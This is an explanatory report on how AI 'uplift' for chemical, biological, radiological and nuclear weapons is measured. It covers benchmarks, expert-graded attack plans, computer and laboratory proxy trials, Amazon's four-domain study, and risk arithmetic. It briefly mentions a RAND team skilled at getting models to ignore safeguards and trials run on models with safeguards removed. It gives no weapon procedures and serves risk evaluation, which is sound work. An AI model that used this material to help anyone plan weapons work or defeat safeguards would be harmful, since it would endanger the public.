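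Researchers cannot run an uplift trial on the real task, because treaties and national laws forbid making biological and chemical weapons and no ethics board would let volunteers try. They use substitutes instead: sets of exam questions, written plans that experts grade, biology problems that people solve on a computer, and supervised laboratory work with harmless materials. Each substitute in this list is closer to the real work than the one before it, but is also slower and more expensive and covers less of the path.

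### Question sets

A question set, or benchmark, tests the model by itself. Developers can run one on every new release and compare the score with that of specialists. In 2026, for its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave an OpenAI model four sets of difficult questions from biology research and laboratory work, and compared its scores with those of experts with doctorates. SecureBio also tested the model as an agent on longer tasks.

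Benchmark scores are most informative about development, and about the advice a model could give during production. They don't measure uplift, because nobody has to use the answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts write the questions in technical language. A beginner may not know what to ask, so a high score can overstate the help that beginners would get. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) explains that scores can also understate that help, because most benchmarks allow the model one attempt, whereas a real user can question several models for hours.

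Tests also wear out. When Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it left out tests that an earlier model had already saturated, which means that the scores were too high to tell newer models apart. (A system card, or model report, is the document in which a developer describes how it tested a model.)

Outsiders often cannot judge a benchmark result because the developer did not report how it ran the test. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks after consulting 23 experts. Its 28 criteria fall under six headings: the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and scoring, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the model's results, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and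 automatic graders. Under the standard, developers report, for example, which result would have ruled a dangerous capability in or out, and whether they decided this beforehand.

Small omissions from a report can change what a score means. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a developer reporting that a model scores "above human average" without specifying which humans. If a developer tests only the version with safeguards, the model will look less dangerous than it would once someone bypasses them. OpenAI converted one published multiple-choice test to an open-ended format, which made it harder and more realistic, but readers can compare the scores with earlier ones only if they know exactly what changed.

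STREAM assesses how well a test is reported, so a developer could meet every criterion with a poor test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with the standard, but all three predate it, so their gaps are not breaches of it. STREAM v1 covers trials with human participants only through some preliminary guidance in an appendix. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines for such trials, including keeping the same model version throughout and checking whether the control group secretly uses AI.

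### Written plans graded by experts

In a planning trial, participants research a task and write down how they would do it, and experts grade the plans. A plan can cover any stage from development to delivery, but participants don't carry it out.

The early trials found little uplift. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a study by the research organisation RAND in which 15 small teams planned a biological attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Experts rated how workable the plans were on a nine-point scale. According to AI CERTs, a certification company that also publishes news, the plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 64 per cent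 of the time. RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk.

A team that specialised in getting models to ignore their safeguards scored highest. With so few teams, one team's skills can affect the results more than the tool it uses, and the average score is a poor measure of what the most capable users could do.

OpenAI's 2024 trial was larger, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of answers on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, described a trial in which teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Meta found no significant uplift over web search for either kind of weapon or either of the two model sizes it tested.

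By 2025 the results had begun to change. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed marking scheme. Zhang and colleagues describe the outcome as notable uplift. It contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 explains that the company made this decision because it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached a level of concern.

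Anthropic's result may differ from RAND's because the models were better, but also because Anthropic removed the safeguards, whereas RAND's participants had trouble with refusals. Chance may also have contributed, since one unusually good planner can noticeably move the average in a group of eight. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 index listed no comparable trial for the six other developers it covered, although OpenAI and Meta had run trials of earlier models.

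In the most detailed planning trial with a 2026 model, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience 16 hours each to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that is already in the scientific literature. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the whole procedure.

| Group | Size | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
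| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone as an agent | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Anthropic reports that the protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than those of a control group of six people who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one still had two critical failures. Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 critical failures notable.

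The table also shows how uncertain the results of such small trials are. Biologists with Opus 4.6 did worse than those with the older Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped, but with ten people in each group the difference could easily be due to chance. An assessor who saw only those two rows might conclude that the models were becoming less helpful.

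Even a clear improvement in a written plan does not show that the later stages have become easier. If a chatbot reduces the serious mistakes in a beginner's boat drawings from six to four, a boat built from them still sinks. The improvement helps only someone who can find and correct the remaining four. In discussing its own trial, Anthropic warns that even experts with a perfect protocol would still face a large gap between having it and carrying it out.

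A planning trial can also miss a gain if it includes only less skilled participants. In a second trial with Mythos Preview, ten biologists tried to construct scenarios for catastrophic harm, and none produced a plan without critical shortcomings. In a separate exercise, more skilled specialists working with the model could consistently construct plans that they considered largely feasible.

### Expert ratings without a control group

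Developers also use red teaming, in which specialists question a model and rate how much it would help an attacker. Red teaming takes less time than a trial, but no comparison group does the same work without the model, so the result is the specialists' opinion about uplift.

Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to rate Mythos Preview's uplift from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. Several experts independently said it helped most in the areas they knew least about. One of them warned that this might be an illusion, since people are also worst at spotting errors outside their own field. That is a good reason to have separate graders check the results.

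The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much such ratings can differ. Two chemistry experts told Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a score of 0, so an average would not reflect any of the three experts' views.

The same card reports an exercise on a harmless task, planning how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Five biologists with doctorates, two of them experts in plant disease and three general microbiologists, each worked with a specialist in language models. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best general team beat one expert team on every measure. This suggests that the model helped the generalists make up for missing expertise. However, every team had the model, so the exercise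 did not measure how far apart the teams would have been without it. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but none of them tried it that way.

Anthropic says it may omit demanding work such as uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. This is reasonable for a single small release, but it means there is less direct evidence about the latest systems than about some older ones. In a review of the September card, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to run larger tests with human participants and arrange independent risk assessments.

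### Biology tasks on a computer

Some work in modern biology, such as interpreting data or designing an experiment, is done entirely on a computer. A trial of these tasks tests whether people can do the work, not only whether they can describe it. Such trials are most informative about the development stage.

The main example comes from Zhang and colleagues, who work mostly at the AI company Scale AI and at SecureBio. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and answered questions for two months, switching between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each usually did one longer task, either with or without AI. The AI users could choose among several leading models from 2025. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, and participants had up to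 13 hours for the longest.

After statistical adjustment, access to AI raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues summarise this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but the interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers. The effect is still large and unlikely to be due to chance.

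On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices with AI outperformed experts who had only the internet. The comparison may overstate the novices' advantage, because the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. On one benchmark, the best model scored 0.605, while the novices with AI scored 0.422. Many users apparently failed to get the best answers out of the models or did not trust them when they should have. More experienced users might gain more, so the result is not an upper limit.

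Access to AI made no clear difference on one of the eight benchmarks, where AI users scored 0.534 and the others 0.582. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, so nobody had to find it. If they are right, much of the uplift on the other benchmarks came from AI helping people find the relevant information, and an actor who already has the right document would gain less. The evidence for this explanation is weak, though, because the researchers also mistakenly left out part of the instructions for that task.

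The trial has other limitations. Only ten people did the question-based tasks, so hundreds of answers may reflect the habits of a few individuals. Some participants had experience of testing AI models, which most novices lack. Participants with AI were overconfident, scoring about 45 per cent on average when they said they were completely certain. In a laboratory, someone who is certain of a wrong answer may waste weeks on it.

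### Laboratory work on harmless tasks

Laboratory trials use harmless proxy tasks that require skills similar to those needed for a dangerous task. Only these trials test practical skill, and their results are mainly evidence about the production stage.

Choosing the task is difficult. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, list five requirements, starting with the most important:

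- It must be safe, even if a participant makes a likely mistake.
- It must be hard enough that few people succeed without AI, since a task that everyone can do leaves no room for improvement.
- It must resemble what the actor in question would have to do, with equipment that such an actor could get.
- It should consist of separate parts, so that someone who fails at one can still attempt the next.
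- Its results should not depend on an observer's opinion.

These requirements conflict. A very hard task leaves room for a large improvement, but if hardly anyone finishes it, researchers will learn little unless they also measure how participants do on its parts. A safe task may leave out what makes the dangerous one difficult, such as the need to avoid harming oneself.

Romero-Severson and colleagues tested their approach on ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. All ten had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT and one of the five without it completed all three days. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. A final laboratory test confirmed the intended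 product for only three people with ChatGPT and two without.

A difference of one person is too small to support an estimate. The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups, and they describe the study as a pilot. Its observations are more useful than its totals. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Participants using o1 found its answers so detailed that reading them slowed the work.

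The largest laboratory trial so far is by Hong and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation Active Site. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological sciences. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, without protocols or teachers. They attempted five tasks that together model the laboratory steps for producing a virus, using harmless substitutes. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

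The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Other measures leaned in AI's favour:

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | How sure the result is |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | Ratio 0.79, with an interval of 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | p = 0.059 |
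| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | p = 0.025 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | 1.42 times as likely to succeed | | Interval of 0.74 to 2.62; 85.5% probability of some benefit |

People with AI also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. The estimate of 1.42 should be treated with some caution because the researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a p-value below 0.005 for claiming a new effect, and neither result for growing cells meets that standard.

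Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful source. Hong and colleagues suggest that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so more access alone may not produce more uplift.

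More than half of the people without AI also managed to grow cells, a task that the researchers had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. For that task, at least, a baseline drawn from expert opinion would have underestimated novices. But the same experts and forecasters expected 12 per cent of the internet group to complete the whole sequence, almost twice the actual figure.

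### How much a null result shows

So few participants completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, so the completion rates of 5.2 and 6.6 per cent don't prove that AI gave no help. If AI had doubled the odds of completion, about nine or ten people in the AI group should have succeeded, compared with about five in the other group, and chance can easily hide a difference that small. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had a 36 per cent probability of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73 per cent probability of detecting a tripling.

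The interval for the ratio is also wide. The result is compatible with AI reducing the completion rate to about a quarter of what it would have been, or multiplying it by 2.6. Readers can reasonably conclude that the models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks, since about 95 per cent of them failed to finish. That is useful to know because some predictions implied a large and obvious effect. But policymakers cannot learn from this result whether AI raises a small chance of success by half, which could matter a great deal for a rare and catastrophic event.

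Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude from such difficulties that researchers should stop aiming for statistical significance and instead use trials to record in detail what people do with the AI and where they go wrong. *Principles and Guidelines*, by contrast, sets a strict threshold for new claims. Detailed observation can show how the AI helps and which tasks deserve a large trial, but a developer that wants to claim its model adds no risk needs a trial that would have detected the risk if it existed.

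The gap between the computer trial and the laboratory trial is real but hard to measure. Both used models from 2025, and the headline figures are 4.16 for the computer trial and 1.42 for the laboratory trial. These figures are not directly comparable, because one is a ratio of odds and the other a ratio of success rates, and the trials had different participants and tasks. It is therefore a coincidence that the first interval starts at 2.63 and the second ends at 2.62. The two trials support only the weaker conclusion that help with biology on a computer does not translate fully into success in the laboratory.

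Hong and colleagues also left out two parts of the path. They supplied the laboratory and materials, so participants did not have to acquire anything, and they tested the tasks separately, so no one had to carry one product through the whole sequence. Past weapons programmes had great difficulty combining the steps. Even a large uplift in the trial would therefore not have shown that the whole path had become much easier.

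### What has been tested

The table shows which parts of the path these trials have covered. It leaves out expert red teaming, tests of models alone, and a July 2026 study by Gupta and colleagues that used the same design for all four kinds of weapon.

| Stage | Nuclear | Radiological | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | None | None | Computer tasks (Zhang and colleagues); written answers (OpenAI, 2024) | None |
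| Acquisition | None | None | Written plans (Anthropic, 2025); written answers (OpenAI, 2024) | None |
| Production | None | None | Laboratory work on proxy tasks (Hong and colleagues; Romero-Severson and colleagues); written protocols (Anthropic, 2026) | None |
| Weaponisation | None | None | Written answers only (OpenAI, 2024) | None |
| Delivery | None | None | Written answers only (OpenAI, 2024) | None |
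| A whole attack, on paper | None | None | Mouton and colleagues; *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |

Only one cell of the table covers practical work. The only trial evidence on weaponisation, the stage where specialists disagree most about AI's value for biological weapons, is what people wrote with the help of GPT-4. Neither laboratory trial included trained biologists, so the trials did not test how much AI could extend what experts can do in practical work.

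Developers have concentrated on biology. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the sections on chemical risks and on radiological and nuclear risks together take up less than a page, while the biological evaluations run to about twelve. The card for its next model, Opus 4.6, has a similar layout. The lighter treatment of nuclear weapons is sensible, since AI cannot supply fissile material, but it is harder to justify for chemical weapons, which a non-state group has used to kill people. Anthropic's assessment of chemical risk for Mythos Preview relied on two experts.

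Law and secrecy explain other gaps. A safe proxy for weaponisation is hard to find because a task close to the real one might teach participants something dangerous. For nuclear weapons, the secrecy that keeps outsiders from judging a model's answers would also prevent anyone from publishing the marking scheme. "None" in the table therefore means that there is no public trial, though governments may have run tests that they do not discuss.

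Even when a trial is legal, its results can be sensitive, because an attacker could learn from them which tasks AI makes easier. Hong and colleagues needed permission to publish from an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security. Two people on the board represented funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop the models, but the funders had no authority over the trial's design. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave dangerous details out of public reports, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Readers would then have to trust the independent body, but they would not have to rely on the developer alone.

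The trials also lag behind the models. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published laboratory trial of novices using a 2026 model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill at using them are improving. Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that anyone could repeat such a trial for every model release. They propose running a few large trials, identifying exactly where the AI helped, and turning those steps into tests that developers can run on each new model. The tests would depend on the quality of the original trials, and would need checking against new laboratory work as people learn to use AI differently.

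## One study design applied to four weapon types

Earlier uplift trials differed in participants, tasks and scoring, so their results do not show whether a model helps more with one kind of weapon than another. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem in their July 2026 study by using a single design for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Non-experts planned an attack on paper, with or without a pre-release language model, and specialists graded the plans stage by stage.

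### From a safety threshold to four tests

In its safety framework, Amazon promises appropriate safeguards before it deploys a model that could give "expert-level, interactive instruction" and enough material uplift over public tools for a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. For their study, Gupta and colleagues turned each phrase of this capability threshold, including the undefined term "material", into a test with a passing mark.

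| Phrase in the threshold | What the study tested | Mark for exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| Material uplift | Whether plans made with the model got better grades than plans made without it | A statistically significant gain of at least 10% of the scale |
| Expert-level | Whether experts rated the scientific instruction as equal to an expert's | At least 10% of ratings |
| Interactive instruction | Whether people's conversations with the model contained technical instruction, identified by keywords | More than 70% of plans |
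| Reliably produce and deploy | How likely experts thought the plans were to work | The success rate of past plots with that kind of weapon |

A model reaches the full threshold only if it exceeds all four marks. Only the first test measures uplift, because the others don't compare people with and without the model.

### Making a plan and improving one

The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered, and ended up with 527 usable participants. For each kind of weapon they formed three groups of between 35 and 49 people:

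- The internet group spent six hours writing a plan with ordinary internet access.
- The model group had the same task and also had the model.
- The revision group wrote a plan with the internet alone, then came back for four hours to improve it with the model.

Comparing the model group with people who had only the internet shows whether the model helps someone make a plan from nothing, which Gupta and colleagues call generative uplift. Comparing the revision group's plans before and after the second session shows whether the model helps someone improve an existing plan, which they call revisionist uplift. A model that cannot produce a workable plan may still find a basic flaw in a beginner's plan. Someone who has been preparing for months is more like a person with an existing plan, and most earlier trials did not measure that kind of help separately.

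In the revision comparison, only the revision group attended a second session, so nobody spent four more hours on a plan with just the internet. Any improvement could come from the model, the extra time or a fresh look at the problem. This should exaggerate revisionist uplift, so a gain is weaker evidence that the model helps, and finding no gain is stronger evidence that it doesn't.

### How the experts graded the plans

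At least two technical and two operational experts graded each plan without being told whether its author had used the model. The technical experts rated each stage for accuracy, completeness and the chance that the science would work. The operational experts, who had backgrounds in fields such as terrorism research, intelligence and policing, rated the chances that the authorities would intervene and that the non-scientific work would succeed. Both groups also judged how likely the whole plan was to work.

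To keep the grading blind, facilitators removed remarks that revealed the use of a model. The expert graders may still have recognised a chatbot's style. Future studies could check this by asking graders to guess which plans involved a model.

The experts graded each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded. A hopeless production plan therefore did not lower the grade for weaponisation, and readers can see which stages the model helped with. But a good grade for a late stage does not mean that the planner would have reached it.

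### When a gain counts as material

A gain on a single measure at a single stage was enough to count as material uplift if it was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, after a correction for the number of measures, and amounted to at least 10 per cent of the scale, or one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The correction is necessary because testing twenty measures at that level will, on average, produce one "significant" difference by chance. The minimum size prevents a real but trivial difference, which a large study can detect, from counting as material uplift.

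A model counted as giving material uplift only if both conditions held for making a plan and for improving one. Gupta and colleagues argue that this requirement gives confidence that a gain is more than statistical noise. It also means that a model could greatly help people who already have a plan and still count as giving no material uplift. This is a real concern, because the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions in at least one domain. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of uplift are fundamentally different, which is a reason to report them separately rather than to require both. In decisions about safeguards, missing a real effect may do more harm than a false alarm, so acting on a gain in either comparison would be more cautious.

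### The results

The percentages in brackets are the marks that the experts' estimates had to reach.

| Test | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material uplift | No | No | Yes | No |
| Instruction rated expert-level | 69% | 19% | 68% | 26% |
| Interactive instruction | 97.8% | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Estimated chance of delivery | 11% (55%) | 7% (26%) | 23% (7%) | 8% (17%) |
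| Estimated chance of mass casualties | 11% (3%) | 2.6% (4%) | 21% (2%) | Not rated |

Only the radiological domain showed material uplift. The plans improved in scientific and technical quality, so under the barrier test the gain concerns the information and design barriers, not physical materials or detection. Gupta and colleagues do not explain why the model helped most in this domain, but list finding out as a high priority.

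The radiological "yes" is also less clear than it appears in the table. Gupta and colleagues' rule requires a gain in both new and revised plans, but their description of this result mentions significant gains only for plans made from scratch. The result is good evidence that the model helped people make new radiological plans, but weaker evidence that it helped them improve existing ones.

In the chemical domain, the model improved the operational side of existing plans but not the science. The gain fell just short of the threshold for material uplift. Because it appeared only in the revision comparison, the extra four hours may explain some or all of it.

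### Why expert-level instruction did not always give uplift

The chemical and radiological domains had almost the same share of expert-level ratings, 69 and 68 per cent, but only the radiological domain showed material uplift. Domains with similar ratings can differ in uplift because expert-level instruction gives little uplift to people who could have found equally good instruction on the internet.

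The other domains fit the same explanation. Experts rated 19 per cent of the model's biological instruction and 26 per cent of its nuclear instruction as expert-level, well above the 10 per cent mark, but neither domain showed material uplift. Good instruction may also fail to improve a plan if the person writing the plan ignores the instruction, misunderstands it or asks about the wrong part of the problem. The published ratings do not show which of these happened.

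### Why the reliability marks differ so much

The reliability test is the hardest to interpret. Gupta and colleagues based its marks on databases of past plots and thefts. Of 387 chemical plots in which someone apparently meant to release an agent, 214 ended in its use, so the mark for chemical delivery is 55 per cent. Only 3 of 42 radiological plots ended in use, so the radiological mark is 7 per cent.

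A kind of weapon with which plotters have nearly always failed therefore has a very low mark, and a mark based on three cases is imprecise. The radiological plans' 23 per cent would have fallen far short of the chemical mark. The experts also gave the radiological plans the highest estimates, so the difference in marks does not explain everything. But a "yes" in one domain and a "no" in another do not mean that plans in the first are that much more workable.

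The estimates may be poorly calibrated. Experts gave the chemical plans an 11 per cent chance of delivery and an 11 per cent chance of mass casualties, which implies that nearly every successful delivery would cause mass casualties. In the historical data used for the marks, only 11 of the 214 chemical attacks, or about 5 per cent, caused mass casualties. The experts may have rated casualties assuming delivery had worked, or they may have overestimated them. Either way, the figures are more useful for comparing plans than as forecasts.

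### What the developer did next

After the study, the developer trained the model on examples aimed at the kinds of help that had caused the uplift, and updated the system that filters its conversations. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the marks in follow-up tests with the same framework. Their conclusion does not give the number of participants or the scores, so readers have little way to check this result.

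The retest measured the safeguards rather than the model's full capability, since a model that refuses to answer gives no uplift, however much it could have explained. Amazon's framework also requires separate evaluations of a model's full capability and its safeguards. A skilled person determined to get round the new safeguards would test them harder than ordinary non-experts would.

The retest also covers only the model the developer changed. Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026) describes Ergo, an open-weight model Amazon released that December. A filter on Amazon's own service would not cover downloaded copies, so an assessor would need separate evidence for Ergo.

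### Which model it was and whether it passed

Gupta and colleagues do not name the model. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) probably describes the same study. Nemesys Insights ran that study for Amazon, it found uplift in the radiological domain, and Amazon added safeguards in response. The match is not certain, because this paper puts the number of participants at nearly 800 and mentions new filters and monitoring but no extra training or retest.

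Krishna and colleagues write that Nova 2.0 Lite remained below the overall CBRN threshold. An appendix to the July paper also summarises its result as below the threshold overall, with the radiological domain slightly above. But the radiological domain exceeded all four marks, and Amazon's threshold refers to "a CBRN weapon", which suggests that one domain should be enough. Neither publication explains why the overall result is negative when only three of the four domains were. Amazon did respond to the radiological result, so the wording may have made little practical difference here, though it would matter to someone who read only the overall verdict.

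### How far the negative results reach

In the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, participants planned an attack through to its effects, but in the nuclear scenario they planned only how to obtain and move fissile material. The nuclear result is therefore no evidence about whether the model could help anyone design a nuclear weapon, produce the material or turn it into a device. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) shows that earlier nuclear tests by Nemesys also dealt with acquisition and transport. This focus is sensible for assessing a non-state group, which could not make the material itself, but an assessor concerned about a state needs other evidence.

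Even for the stages they cover, the studies with negative results could have missed a real effect. As an invented example, suppose that the model raises grades by one point out of ten, that grades typically vary by about two points from plan to plan, and that each group has 45 people. A simple comparison at the 5 per cent level would detect the gain about two times in three. If the researchers corrected for twenty measures, they would detect it only about one time in four, and their rule would then require a second gain in the revision comparison. This is why "no material uplift" is a weaker finding than "no uplift".

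A stronger model might also have given different results. *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, June 2026) quotes Peter DeSantis as saying that Amazon's models "haven't been at the frontier". Gupta and colleagues note in their review of earlier trials that Anthropic reported a 2.53-fold uplift for Claude Opus 4 in its biological planning trial. This contrast makes it unsafe to apply the negative biological result to other companies' systems, though it doesn't prove that Opus 4 was more helpful, because the two trials differed in much besides the model.

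These results all come from plans that nobody carried out. The experts could judge whether a described step was correct, but not whether the person who wrote it could have performed it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which the study shares with earlier planning trials. Someone with a mediocre plan might also do better than its grade would predict, by learning from mistakes.

### Who ran the study, and do its figures agree?

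Amazon evaluated its own model with help from a contractor, Nemesys. People from both companies wrote the July paper, and Nemesys had already tested earlier Amazon models, although Krishna and colleagues call the Nemesys study independent. A contractor that hopes for more work has some reason to avoid unwelcome findings. However, Nemesys did report the radiological uplift. In an earlier assessment of biological risk, described in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), it also found that the model had directly answered 44 questions that experts thought it should definitely refuse. Reporting these findings is some evidence of candour, but it doesn't replace a test by a body that the developer neither pays nor chooses.

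Several figures in the July paper are inconsistent. The group sizes in its results table add up to 531, but the text gives 527, a difference of less than one per cent that could hardly change a result. The recruitment section lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, a total of 78, but the conclusion gives 67. Double counting probably explains this second difference. The paper says that the radiological and nuclear technical experts, 11 in each domain, were largely the same people, and counting them once gives 67.

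The paper gives inconsistent passing marks for the reliability test, which could mislead a reader more seriously. A note under the results table gives the mark as 70 per cent, but the text and an appendix use the much lower historical rates. At 70 per cent, the radiological plans would have failed, though the paper says they passed. The note most likely refers to the interactive-instruction test, which has a 70 per cent mark.

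The paper also describes the expert-level ratings sometimes as ratings of plans and sometimes as ratings of conversations. There were 353 model-assisted plans and 6,829 conversations, so "69 per cent expert-level" could mean that most chemical plans were expert-level or that most chemical conversations were. The uplift result does not depend on which is right, but anyone who quotes the 19 to 69 per cent range should say that the unit is unclear.

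## Combining the stages into one judgement

The experts in Amazon's study graded each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded. An assessor who wants one judgement about the whole path needs estimates that meet the same condition, expressed as probabilities instead of grades. The chance of completing the path is then the product of the chances at each stage:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Here p₃ is the chance that an actor who has completed the first two stages also completes the third. With that definition, the formula is an exact rule of probability and holds even if actors who do well at one stage tend to do well at the next. Assessors go wrong when they use figures that don't fit the definition, such as the average success rate of everyone who might attempt a stage.

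The size of the risk also depends on how many actors try and how much damage a success would do. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, therefore multiply three terms:

expected harm per year = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. Suppose actors make 20 attempts a year, each with a 0.009 chance of success, and a success causes 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 18 units a year. That is an average over many years. Most years would pass without a successful attack, since the chance of at least one success in a given year is about 17 per cent.

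AI's contribution is the difference between expected harm with and without it. If AI doubled P and raised the number of attempts by half, expected harm would triple to 54 units, with 36 of those due to AI. An assessor who studied only P would attribute 18 units to AI.

### A worked example

The figures below are invented and do not describe any weapon.

| Stage | Chance of success after the earlier stages | Most that improving this stage alone can multiply the total by |
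|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 1.11 |
| Second | 0.5 | 2 |
| Third | 0.1 | 10 |
| Fourth | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Fifth | 0.5 | 2 |

The product is 0.009, or about one success in 110 attempts. Making the first stage certain raises the product only to 0.01, a factor of 1.11. Doubling the third stage from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the product to 0.018. Both changes add ten percentage points to a stage, but the second adds nine times as much to the chance of overall success. An uplift in percentage points is therefore hard to interpret without the baseline for that stage.

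The last column is calculated by writing the total as p × R, where p is the chance of success at the stage that AI improves and R is the product of the chances at all the other stages. If AI raises p to q, the total becomes q × R, which is q/p times what it was. Since q cannot exceed 1, improving one stage can multiply the total by at most 1/p.

This rule is a quick check on alarming claims. If an actor already completes development nine times in ten, even perfect advice about development can increase that actor's overall chance of success by no more than 11 per cent. A stage that the actor completes only one time in ten leaves room for a tenfold increase, although AI may be unable to provide any of it.

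The limit applies only when AI helps with a single stage. If AI made success at the first stage certain and raised the chance of success at each of the other four by a fifth, the chance of completing the path would rise by a factor of about 2.3, to 0.021. That is a larger gain than doubling the chance of success at the hardest stage alone. Gains of a fifth are also hard to detect. At the third stage, the chance of success would rise from 10 to 12 per cent, and a trial would need roughly 3,800 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Small trials of each stage could therefore all fail to detect an effect even if AI more than doubled the chance of completing the path.

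### Differences between actors

Suppose that 1 per cent of potential attackers are highly skilled and have a 0.9 chance of passing each of two stages, while everyone else has a 0.1 chance. The average success rate at each stage is 0.108, and multiplying the two averages gives 0.012. The true rate of passing both stages is 0.018, about 50 per cent higher, because the same skilled people tend to pass both.

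The mistake is in the second average. The share of skilled people rises from one in a hundred at the start to one in twelve among those who pass the first stage. That group's chance of passing the second stage is 0.167, so the correct chance of passing both is 0.108 × 0.167, or 0.018. A trial that gives everyone the second task, whether or not they passed the first, measures 0.108 instead of 0.167.

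The error grows quickly with the number of stages. Over five stages like these, multiplying the averages gives about 15 successes per million attempts, but the true figure is about 5,900, roughly 400 times higher. Nearly all the successes come from the skilled 1 per cent. Doubling everyone else's chance at every stage would raise the total by only 5 per cent, whereas raising the skilled group's chance at every stage from 0.9 to 0.95 would raise it by 31 per cent. These results depend on the invented proportions and would change if skilled people were less willing to attack.

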